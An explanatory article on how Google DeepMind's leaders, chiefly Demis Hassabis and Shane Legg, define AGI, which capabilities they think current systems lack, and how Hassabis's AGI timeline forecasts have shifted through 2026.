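# Google DeepMind's Leaders on Missing Breakthroughs, Continuity and Accelerating AI Progress

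## The people, and what they mean by AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, rather than only one, such as playing chess. Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models, has long had AGI as its goal. Its leaders often discuss in public how far off they think AGI is, what they think present systems lack, and whether AI will soon do much of the work of improving AI. In 2025 some of the lab's researchers also published the assumptions behind their safety planning. These statements do not obviously agree, partly because the speakers use the word AGI for different things.

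### Who runs the lab

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it four years later. In April 2023 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, merged DeepMind with Google Brain, Google's other large AI team, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. Pichai and Hassabis told employees in *Google DeepMind* that the change would speed up progress and help them develop more capable systems more safely. Legg became the lab's chief AGI scientist. Suleyman had already left and now runs Microsoft AI.

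Koray Kavukcuoglu rose through the lab's research side and was its chief technology officer. In June 2025 Pichai gave him the new post of chief AI architect for all of Google. According to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025), he also became a senior vice president reporting directly to Pichai.

The larger change came on 5 August 2026, when Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was stepping back from running the lab. In his letter, which Gruber (2026) quotes, Hassabis wrote that he was handing over "day-to-day operational responsibilities" to have time for the big picture. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role* noted that he also remained head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery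 company. Kavukcuoglu took over the lab and remained chief AI architect. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Kavukcuoglu leads the lab as a senior vice president under Pichai, not as chief executive, and that the restructuring followed model delays and a string of prominent departures.

So when Hassabis spoke about AI progress before August 2026, he spoke as the person running the lab. Since then that has been Kavukcuoglu.

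In the same letter, Hassabis wrote that he had worked towards AGI all his life and now felt it was "close at hand" (passage quoted in full in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role*, 2026). He sets a very high bar for AGI, which makes the claim bolder.

### Hassabis: everything the mind can do

At Davos in January 2026 Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all". Fortune (2026) reported that he included the "highest levels of human creativity". Hassabis thinks the system must produce breakthrough conjectures of its own, which he called "much harder" than solving an equation or proving somebody else's conjecture. According to heise's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he gave Einstein, Picasso and Mozart as the standard.

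*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on what might come after AGI, mentions an AI-built proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that a solution can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. By Hassabis's standard, the proof is an impressive answer to a problem that people posed, and a system would still have to show that it could come up with a question of that quality.

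Hassabis places superintelligence beyond AGI, with abilities that no human has. His examples were thinking in 14 dimensions and plugging directly into systems such as weather satellites.

### Legg: what people can typically do

Legg helped name the field. Around 2001, the researcher Ben Goertzel was planning a book on the old ambition of building machines that can think about anything, and Legg suggested putting "general" in the title. Neither knew that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology. Legg meant the term to refer to a field of study. When people began asking online when AGI would arrive, it came to mean a kind of machine, and so needed a definition. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg conceded that it was perhaps a mistake not to define the term at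 the start.

He had tried for a mathematical definition. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, building on work with Marcus Hutter, Legg scored an agent π by its performance in every computable environment μ:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V_μ(π)

Here V_μ(π) is the reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that reproduces that environment. Simple environments therefore count for more. Nobody can compute K exactly. It also depends on which computer runs the program, so choosing a different computer changes the weights of the tasks. Legg told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he had never resolved this (Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*). To avoid the problem, he took human intelligence, in the world humans live in, as the reference point.

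That led to the definition Legg uses now. *Minimal AGI* is an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". A lower bar would let a system pass while failing at things anybody would expect of a person, and a much higher one would exclude many people, whom Legg assumes to have general intelligence. Above minimal AGI he puts *full AGI*, which covers the whole range of human thought, including new theories in physics and great symphonies. Beyond that is artificial superintelligence (ASI), for which he says he has never found a definition without serious problems.

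Hassabis's AGI is thus close to Legg's full AGI. The two founders use the same term for different milestones, which might be many years apart.

Legg has described how he would test for the lower one. Examiners first assemble a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, on which they know how people typically perform. A system that fails any of them fails the test. If it passes them all, a second team gets a month or two to find a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot, and may look inside the system while searching. If the team finds nothing, Legg would say that AGI has arrived for practical purposes. In December 2025 he thought no system had reached that point. The models of the time could speak some 150 languages, but he found them weak at learning a new skill over an extended period and unreliable at counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram.

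### The Levels of AGI

Legg is also one of eight co-authors of the scheme from which the lab takes most of its vocabulary. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI and proposed replacing the single threshold with levels. They rate a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it does that well. The ratings depend on what a system can do, not on how it works inside or whether anyone has put it to use. The system must be able to learn new skills, but it doesn't need physical ones.

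| Level | Performance compared with people | Example in one narrow field | Definitions of AGI that fall here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator | none |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | early rule-based programs | that of Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, for whom the chatbots of 2023 already qualified |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Legg's and Suleyman's |
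| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none named |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | OpenAI's: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures) | artificial superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues did not assign a level to Hassabis's definition, but it belongs near the top of Level 4 or at the border of Level 5, since a system that matches the very best people in every field outperforms almost everyone. Suleyman's entry refers to what he calls artificial capable intelligence, AI that can carry out complex, multi-step tasks in the open world. His proposed test was to give a system $100,000 and see whether it could make $1 million within several months.

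The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so a system's English is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. To earn a level, a system must reach it on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues declined to specify that share, though they expected it to be very high and probably short of 100 per cent, and they did not propose a benchmark. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a follow-up from the lab in May 2026, tries to supply the missing groundwork by listing the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match.

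Two later papers, both co-written by Legg, use different levels of this scale. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the safety plan mentioned above, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) prepare for Level 4, or Exceptional AGI. They define it as a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" alone to mean Level 2, which they describe as median human ability on most cognitive tasks. This differs slightly from the definition by Morris and colleagues, who compared systems with people who have the relevant skill. Since the median adult cannot translate Portuguese, for example, their comparison for that task would be the median adult who knows the language.

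DeepMind researchers have also raised the threshold for superintelligence. In the Levels scheme, a superintelligence outperforms every individual human. Genewein and colleagues describe a system that reliably beats groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years.

### One model, several verdicts

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would have counted ChatGPT, as it stood in September 2023, as AGI because it could discuss almost any subject, work in several languages and pick up a task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues rated it Level 1 because it wrote short essays and simple code about as well as a median skilled adult, but did little better than an unskilled person on most tasks, including mathematics. It would have failed the first stage of Legg's test.

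An improved version from OpenAI might do nearly everything as well as the median skilled adult, learn new skills as it goes, and write better code than 99 programmers in 100, but still miscount the lines in a diagram. On the Levels scheme it would be Competent AGI, since "most tasks" allows for a weakness like this. By Legg's own test it would not be even minimal AGI, because one such gap is enough to fail. The two measures give different results here, although Morris and colleagues filed Legg's definition under Competent.

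If OpenAI then fixed the diagram reading and Legg's second team found no other gap, Legg would say that AGI had arrived. Shah and colleagues would still consider the model well short of the system they plan for, since its work in law or biology would be only average for the profession. If it reached the 99th percentile on a wide range of tasks, it would become Exceptional AGI, but Hassabis could still decline to call it AGI, because a physicist at the 99th percentile is very good but not Einstein.

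Forecasts of AGI depend on how the forecaster defines it. Legg has said that when he talks to people who predict a different date for AGI, he often finds that they define the term differently, and in some cases that he agrees with them about what will happen.

### Three questions about the road ahead

People who agree on a definition of AGI can still disagree about how AI will reach it. They tend to differ on whether something fundamental is missing, whether progress will come in jumps, and whether AI will speed up its own development.

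Companies build today's systems by training large neural networks with vast amounts of data and computing power, and they keep making the methods more efficient. More of the same may be enough to reach AGI, or some ability, such as learning from experience after training, may require an idea nobody has had yet. Hassabis has long leaned towards the second view. Legg sees no fundamental blocker but expects changes to the design of the models, so some of their disagreement may be over what counts as a breakthrough.

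The question about jumps is how much capability developers get for what they put in. If a lab uses ten times as much computing power for its next model and gets one that is clearly better but recognisably of the same kind, that is gradual progress, even if it takes only a month. Shah and colleagues' example of a jump is a single step from current chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. They assume that nothing so abrupt will happen, but deliberately assume nothing about how quickly progress will happen in calendar time.

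AI could speed up its own development through a loop in which AI systems take over part of the research that improves AI, and the improved systems then do more of it. But research also tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Genewein and colleagues describe these two effects as racing each other, and warn that it is hard to measure which is ahead while the loop is only beginning.

A person's answer to one of these questions doesn't determine their answers to the others. Someone who believes that a breakthrough is missing can still expect smooth progress, if the new idea works poorly at first and researchers improve it over several generations of models. They may expect AI to help find the idea, or doubt that it will. Someone who thinks nothing is missing may expect the self-improvement loop to run fast, or to stall because experiments need more computing power than anyone can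 buy. Genewein and colleagues treat a paradigm shift and self-improvement as separate routes from AGI to superintelligence, and add that both could happen at the same time.

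## Hassabis's case that one or two breakthroughs are missing

Hassabis expects foundation models such as Gemini to be at the core of AGI. These models learn general patterns from text, images and video before anyone puts them to a particular use. He also thinks there is about an even chance that something important is still missing, which building larger models alone won't provide. In a Davos interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he disagreed with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who regards foundation models as a dead end. For Hassabis, the only debate was whether they are "a key component or the only component" of AGI.

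In April 2026, Hassabis put the odds that AGI still needs one or two big ideas at "about 50-50". He was speaking in *Demis Hassabis*, an interview with Garry Tan for the start-up investor Y Combinator. Tan asked how much of AGI's final design already exists, and named three ingredients. Pre-training teaches a network to predict the next fragment of text across much of the internet. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then adjusts it towards answers that people rate highly. Chain of thought has it write out intermediate steps before it answers. Hassabis was "pretty sure" that all three would be in the final system. He then listed some abilities that remained unsolved, and said existing techniques might scale up to those with incremental innovation. If not, he thought one or two big ideas were still to come, but no more than that.

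In *Demis Hassabis*, an interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings, Hassabis gave the same odds and expected any new component to sit on top of foundation models rather than replace them. When Kantrowitz pressed him, he leaned towards thinking that new ideas would be necessary. His count of the missing breakthroughs varies a little more. According to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), he told Bloomberg in January that there might be one or two to go, "maybe a small handful, less than five".

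It would be hard to tell whether these odds were right. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that scaling up also involves innovation, so if a lab reached AGI after a few hundred clever modifications, people could argue about whether scaling alone had been enough. He is mildly positive about scaling itself. He told Stebbings that the first few generations of large language models almost doubled in performance each time, and that the returns since then have been smaller but still very substantial.

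He also has an interest in the answer. In the same conversation he credited Google and DeepMind with about 90 per cent of the breakthroughs behind modern AI, and said he would bet on them to make any that are missing. If scale were enough, Google would have less of an edge over other companies that can afford the chips. But his lab was preparing for more than one outcome. In IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), the transcript of a February event at the Indian Institute of Science, he said roughly half his team worked on immediate priorities such as Gemini, and the other half on research that might pay off in 18 months to two years or more.

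### How large a breakthrough he means

According to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, Hassabis expects "one or two more transformer-level breakthroughs". He was more cautious in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), where he said he "would not be surprised" if a few advances on the level of transformers or deep reinforcement learning were still needed.

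Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. The leading language systems before it read a sentence one word at a time and squeezed everything they had read into a list of numbers of fixed length. Early words tended to fade. The method was also slow, because the computer could not start on the fiftieth word until it had finished the forty-ninth. A transformer compares all the words (strictly, tokens, which are words or parts of words) with one another directly. Each token i gets three lists of numbers: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. Its new representation z_i is a weighted average of the values:

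z_i = Σ_j w_ij · v_j, where w_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key lists. The weight w_ij is large when token j's key matches token i's query, however far apart the two tokens are in the text. A computer can calculate all these averages at the same time, so a lab could train on far more text by adding chips. Most of the progress since then in chatbots, and much of it in image and video models, relies on this design.

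Deep reinforcement learning combined two older ideas, neural networks that interpret raw input and learning to act by trial and error, guided by a reward. DeepMind's first big success was a program that learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen. In a Stanford talk transcribed by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled that for months the program could not win a single point at Pong, and that he wondered whether the company was ten or twenty years too early. Then it won a point, and soon it was winning games. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, came from the same line of work.

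So the claim is larger than "one or two more improvements" suggests, because each of these ideas led to about a decade of progress. But neither needed a new science, and other researchers could copy each idea quickly once it worked.

### Continual learning and memory

Developers fix a foundation model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned, when they finish training it. When a user later corrects a mistake, the correction stays in that conversation or in a file of notes, and the model itself doesn't change. Hassabis thinks this is one reason AI agents can't do whole jobs. They do parts of tasks well but adapt poorly to the particular setting they work in.

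The obvious remedy would be to keep training the model as it works, but training on new examples alone erodes old abilities. Each training step changes the weights slightly to reduce the error on the current examples, without protecting what the network learned from earlier ones. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the late 1980s. Developers avoid it by mixing all the data together and training once, over months. A bigger model can hold more knowledge, but its weights are just as fixed once it is released. Hassabis told Stebbings that nobody had quite worked out how to fit new learning into a system that took months to train.

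He wrote his doctorate on the hippocampus, the part of the brain that does something like this. The brain replays the day's episodes during sleep and works some of them into what it already knows. DeepMind borrowed the idea for its Atari program, which stored its past play and trained on it repeatedly. Hassabis also sees a possible approach in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, later DeepMind programs that kept improving by playing against themselves. But a program can play as many new games of Go as it needs, and every game has a clear winner. A month of office work offers neither unlimited practice nor such clear results, and Hassabis says it remains to be seen whether the technique will transfer.

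Google's first product in this direction was Personal Intelligence, a January 2026 feature that tailors Gemini to its user. Hassabis called it "baby steps". He wanted a deeper technique than showing the model the user's data, one that would change the model over time. He told Kantrowitz that this technique "has not been cracked yet".

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks continual learning is nearly solved. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method that keeps resetting a small share of a network's little-used units so the network can keep learning. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning, but they have not built it yet. Sutton also thinks language models account for roughly a quarter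 of intelligence, so he believes far more is missing than Hassabis does.

Current models have a context window instead of long-term memory. The window is the text, images or video that a model can take into account at one time. Hassabis compares it to human working memory, though working memory holds about seven digits and a context window may hold a million tokens or more. Developers put everything in it, including things that are unimportant or wrong. Hassabis calls this brute force, and agreed with Tan that it is a kind of duct tape.

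Context windows keep growing, but Hassabis gives two reasons to doubt that this will close the gap. First, even a perfect record has to be searched for whatever matters to the current decision, and that takes computation. Second, life produces a great many tokens. He told Y Combinator that a million tokens hold about 20 minutes of live video, and that an assistant that understood somebody's life would need a month or two. At that rate, one month of waking hours, at 16 hours a day, comes to about 1.4 billion tokens. A plain transformer compares every token with every other, so a window 1,440 times as long needs about two million times as many comparisons. Engineers have approximations that need less computation, but they involve choosing what to ignore, and choosing well is most of what Hassabis means by memory. He thinks there is a lot of room for invention here.

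### Planning and world models

Hassabis says current systems can plan only over short periods, whereas people study for four years to get a better job ten years later. Part of the difficulty is that long-range plans are hierarchical. Someone who wants a degree must divide that goal into courses and the courses into weeks of work, then revise the lower levels when something goes wrong while still pursuing the degree.

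Models now plan mainly through chain of thought, writing out steps and continuing from them. Hassabis tests this by playing chess against Gemini and reading its reasoning. In a part of the April interview transcribed in StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026), he described a recurring failure in which Gemini considers a move, identifies it as a blunder, finds nothing better, and goes back and plays it. More computing power allows a longer chain of thought, but length does not help if the reasoning loops, which Hassabis says he often sees. He suggested monitoring the chain and interrupting it partway through. He also said that "one or two tweaks" might be enough to close gaps of this kind, so he doesn't assume that each item on his list needs its own breakthrough.

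DeepMind is returning to some of its older methods here, including Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used. A neural network proposes a few plausible moves, and the program plays each one forward, estimates who is winning, and searches the promising branches further. That works in Go because the rules determine exactly what position follows from each move. Outside games, a planner has to predict the consequences of its actions.

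This is the purpose of a world model, an internal model of how an environment behaves. A robot with a good one could simulate several ways of clearing a table and reject those that end with a broken glass. Hassabis also sees physical skill as part of AGI itself, and at Davos he added physical intelligence on the level of elite athletes to his definition.

Language models learn a good deal about the physical world from text. But Hassabis argues that text cannot capture the dynamics of space, intuitive physics or the experience of having a body, according to TeamDay's *Demis Hassabis*, a summary of a DeepMind podcast. If he is right, more text will not help much. Other kinds of data are hard to get. Robots have produced relatively few recordings of physical work, and Hassabis told Bloomberg that synthetic data is much harder to make for the physical world than for the digital one.

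DeepMind's video generator Veo learned from video how liquids flow and shadows fall, well enough to look right, though Hassabis concedes that its physics is not exact. Genie 3 goes further and turns a written prompt into a world that a player can move around in. In February 2026 its worlds stayed coherent for one minute. Hassabis expected to lengthen that over the next four to five years, which is slow compared with his hopes for AGI. He told Kantrowitz that the plan is to eventually merge language, images and video into one model.

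Hassabis has underestimated how much a model could learn from text before, which gives some reason to doubt that world models must come from another source. At Stanford he said that the only real scientific surprise of the past 15 years was how well transformers learned language from the internet alone, without acting in the world. He now suspects that language is more grounded in reality than linguists thought, and that people who rate a model's answers pass on a little of their own grounding.

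### Uneven ability

Hassabis calls current systems "jagged intelligences". They reach gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, but make elementary errors when someone rewords a simple question. A human mathematician that capable would not make those errors.

Hassabis told Bloomberg that to hand over a task completely, you need a system that is good at all of it, and that 95 per cent is not enough. If a model can handle nineteen of a job's twenty stages, a person still has to supervise the work, know which stage the model can't handle, and be there for it.

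His case against scale is weakest for this gap. Larger models and more training have fixed many failures, and developers can train on each new one. His reply, in effect, is that fixing known failures doesn't explain why new ones keep appearing. He told Tan that models seem to lack something like introspection about their reasoning, and that this might be what is missing. But the remark about one or two tweaks also applied to this gap.

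### Inventing, as opposed to solving

Hassabis uses Go to illustrate the originality he wants from AI. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37, a new strategy in an existing game that no strong human player would have considered. Hassabis wants a system that could invent Go itself from a short description of a game that has rules you can learn in five minutes, takes many lifetimes to master, looks beautiful and fits into an afternoon. The equivalent in science is coming up with a breakthrough conjecture, which his definition of AGI requires.

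His account of what today's methods can do helps explain why this is hard. DeepMind looks for problems with a vast number of possible answers, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective to maximise. Choosing the best move in Go meets all three conditions, as does predicting the shape of a protein. Inventing a beautiful game does not meet the third condition, because nobody can write down a formula for beauty or depth. Without a score, reinforcement learning has nothing to maximise, however much computing power a lab has. Human judges could provide a rough score, but at the same event in Bangalore the institute's director, Govindan Rangarajan, warned that such feedback tends to average out people's tastes and lead a system back to ordinary results.

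DeepMind has two systems that do part of the work of discovery. AI co-scientist generates research hypotheses for human scientists. AlphaEvolve has a language model write variations of a computer program, scores them automatically, keeps the best and repeats. In April Hassabis said that he had not yet seen AI make a "true genuine, you know, massive discovery", though he thought it was coming. He also allowed that nothing might be missing, because a sufficiently creative person who used the tools all day might get them to invent something comparable to Go. In that case the problem would have been how people used the systems.

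### The Einstein test

To test for invention, Hassabis would train a model only on what people knew before one of Einstein's discoveries and see whether it made the discovery itself. Accounts of the test differ because he has described at least two versions. He told Y Combinator in April 2026 that the cut-off would be 1901 and the target would be Einstein's work of 1905, including special relativity. In Hassabis and Manyika, the cut-off is 1910 and the target is general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The IISc transcript from February also has general relativity as the target, but gives a cut-off of 1911 and misprints 1915 as 1950. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese report on an interview Hassabis gave in October, dates the 1901 version to February, so it seems to have combined the two versions.

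The versions are not equally hard. Training data ending in 1901 would include Maxwell's equations, the failure of the Michelson–Morley experiment to detect motion through the ether, and Max Planck's 1900 formula for the energy of radiation. It would not include Philipp Lenard's measurements of the photoelectric effect, published in 1902, which Einstein used in 1905. The model would also have to make several discoveries, since Einstein's 1905 papers covered Brownian motion and the photoelectric effect as well as relativity. Training data ending in 1910 would include special relativity, Hermann Minkowski's geometry of space-time and Einstein's 1907 insight that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. The remaining task was enormous and took Einstein until 1915, but he had already identified the problem by 1910.

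Mentat's *The Einstein test* describes a third variant, from Google's developer conference in May 2026, in which the model receives the puzzling experimental results of the period. Those results indicate where to look, and working that out unaided is part of what Hassabis wants to measure.

All of them share a practical problem. People had written far less by 1901 than developers use to train a modern model, and much of it was not about physics. A model trained only on those texts would be weak at everything, so it might fail for lack of data rather than lack of creativity. Adding modern text would make the model stronger but would also give it the answer. Hassabis said in April that "maybe we should just run that test" and keep running it as models improve.

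Hassabis would not accept a single pass as proof of AGI. He told Manyika that he would want several clear cases of invention before he considered a system a candidate, and then an exhaustive search for holes in its abilities. As examples of such holes, he said that a language model could not play chess to a decent amateur standard or learn a new game.

### How the list has changed

In January 2025 Hassabis named reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency and the ability to invent hypotheses as missing. He was already asking whether a system could have invented Go or come up with relativity. In December 2025, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a forum post about a DeepMind podcast, he singled out continual learning and world models. According to the post, he sometimes seems to use "long-term memory" to mean continual learning,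 so part of the change may be in terminology.

Hassabis's list of missing capabilities was fairly stable through the first half of 2026. Continual learning came first or nearly first each time, memory and consistency were usually included, and creativity came up whenever he explained how high his bar for AGI is. World models appeared less consistently. He included them at Davos, left them out of his direct answer to Tan in April, and included them again in late May as an understanding of the physical world, in Aperture's *Demis Hassabis AGI 框架与判断* (2026). In October, 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) reported that he was bringing his forecast forward, with several technical limits still to overcome.

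Hassabis's list of what is missing has changed most clearly on reasoning. At the start of 2025 he listed reasoning as a whole, but by 2026 he had narrowed this to long-term reasoning. In between, labs trained models to produce long chains of thought and reached Olympiad gold. Steady work on existing models mostly closed this gap in about a year.

### The case that scale and engineering will be enough

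People who expect no breakthrough to be necessary can point to that record. Reasoning looked like a missing ingredient, but labs turned out to be able to train it. Hassabis had not expected transformers to handle language as well as they did. They can also argue that a substitute only has to work well enough. If an assistant keeps good notes, searches them well and gets a new model every few months, its user may not care that the weights stay fixed between updates.

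Mathematical results in 2026 gave them much stronger evidence. Fortune dates the run of results from mid-2025, when models first solved five of the six Olympiad problems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős, and in July the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, settled the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when polynomial maps can be reversed. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians had confirmed the proof by the next day.

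In April, Hassabis guessed that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis, or a problem of the same standing, in "a couple of years". It took less than seven months, but his guess was still much closer than most. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035, and as recently as July had expected one in the 2040s.

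Hassabis had answered the argument based on such results before the biggest of them arrived. At Davos he said that however many Erdős problems AI solved, it was far from true invention. In April he said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be amazing, but that it would be "another level harder" to devise a new set of problems that leading mathematicians thought worth a lifetime's work. So the proof does not refute him by his own standard. Noam Brown of OpenAI, a rival lab, makes nearly the same distinction. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes him as saying, after one of OpenAI's own results, that its model was not yet building new branches of mathematics.

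Hassabis's distinction is less clear than he suggests, because hard proofs often require invention. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports the mathematician Timothy Gowers's view that, on inspection, the approach behind AI's earlier successes usually turned out not to be especially novel, and that a suitable expert could have found it with a small hint. He said he would change his mind when a model produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, a question about patterns in large sets that mathematicians settled with an unexpectedly short argument.

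Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof is much closer to that. He writes that he chose the direction by noticing how two ideas combined in a simplified setting and finding the real setting that resembled it, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. He credits Claude with dozens of astonishing steps and singles out its suggestion about how long a certain chain of constructions had to be, which he expected to make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs. A human picked the problem and the line of attack, so this was not a system inventing Go, but it was more than a search through known techniques.

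Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that this may be mathematics' move 37. Hassabis could agree and still hold his position, because he uses move 37 as his example of what is not enough.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". A proof in Lean either passes or fails, and a lab can train on that result millions of times. Most of the abilities that remain on Hassabis's list have no such test, or have one that takes years. That makes them good candidates for what scaling will not produce. It also makes his claim about invention slow to check, because mathematicians would need decades to find out whether a model's conjecture deserved a lifetime of study.

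## How Hassabis's forecast moved from a decade to two or three years

Hassabis's list of missing abilities barely changed during 2026, but he moved his date for AGI closer. In October he told Ben Cohen of *The Wall Street Journal* that AGI was two to three years away, and said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Earlier in 2026 his estimate had been three to five years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Other outlets reported longer past estimates.

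Hassabis usually says how many years away AGI is rather than naming a date. "Five years" means 2030 if he says it in 2025 and 2031 if he says it in 2026, so repeating the same number after a year moves the predicted date a year later. To keep the same date, he would have to give a smaller number each year.

### The forecasts in order

Hassabis is usually credited with forecasting AGI "within a decade" in 2023 and 2024. That sets a latest date but no earliest one, so someone who expected AGI in 2028 could have said the same. In January 2025, he gave a narrower range, saying AGI was "probably three to five years away" in the interview where he listed reasoning, planning and memory as missing.

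His next forecasts were longer. *Letters #314/315* (Gee, 2026) prints transcripts of two conversations between Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In Paris in February 2025, Hassabis gave AGI "maybe a 50% chance in five years". When the moderator reminded him of this at Davos in January 2026, he said he was "still on the same timeline", and later in the conversation he put his timelines at five to ten years. Kantrowitz's *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* also reports that range from Davos, and The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade* reports it from a 2025 event at the lab's London office. A month after Davos, at a summit in India, his estimate was "maybe in the next five to eight years", according to CEOInterviews' *Demis Hassabis on AGI*.

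The shorter forecasts began in April 2026, when Hassabis told Stebbings there was a very good chance of AGI within five years (transcribed by Versolexis). In May he said "around 2030, plus or minus" on stage at Google's developer conference (Blizine, 2026), and at Stanford the same week he said 2030, plus or minus a year. The automatic transcript that McDowell published has "20, 30 plus or minus a year", which could be misread as 20 or 30 years. Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO* gives the year as 2030.

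| When | Where | What he said | Arrival it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | as usually reported | within a decade | by 2033 or 2034 |
| January 2025 | interview | probably three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
| February 2025 | Paris, with Amodei | 50 per cent chance in five years | even odds by 2030 |
| 2025 | DeepMind's London office | five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | Davos | "same timeline" as in Paris; also five to ten years | even odds by 2030; also 2031 to 2036 |
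| February 2026 | AI summit in India | maybe five to eight years | 2031 to 2034 |
| April 2026 | Stebbings's podcast | very good chance within five years | by 2031 |
| May 2026 | Stanford | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| July 2026 | his own essay | "only a few short years" | no year given |
| October 2026 | *The Wall Street Journal* | two to three years | 2028 to 2029 |

The table has no separate row for the "three to five years" forecast from earlier in 2026. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese report on the October interview, places it at Stanford in June. But the Stanford talk took place in May, and the phrase does not appear in the transcript, which the university posted in June. It is probably a paraphrase of Hassabis's Stanford forecast of 2029 to 2031, which is roughly three to five years from May 2026.

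### How much of the change is the calendar

A forecast wait can shorten because time has passed or because the forecaster has changed his mind. If the expected wait is w₁ years on one date and w₂ years when forecast again t years later, the passage of time alone shortens it by t years, so the forecaster has brought the date forward by w₁ − w₂ − t years. For a range such as "five to ten years", the midpoint is good enough. In October 2026 the midpoint of Hassabis's forecast was 2.5 years, which points to spring 2029.

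| Earlier forecast | Middle of its range | Fall in the wait by October 2026 | Due to the calendar | Real revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025: three to five years | early 2029 | 1.5 years | 1.75 years | 0.25 years later |
| January 2026: five to ten years | mid-2033 | 5 years | 0.75 years | 4.25 years earlier |
| May 2026: 2030, plus or minus one | mid-2030 | 1.6 years | 0.4 years | 1.2 years earlier |

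About 85 per cent of the change in Hassabis's forecast since Davos is a real revision. His October 2026 forecast does not revise the one he gave in January 2025, because it falls entirely within that earlier range.

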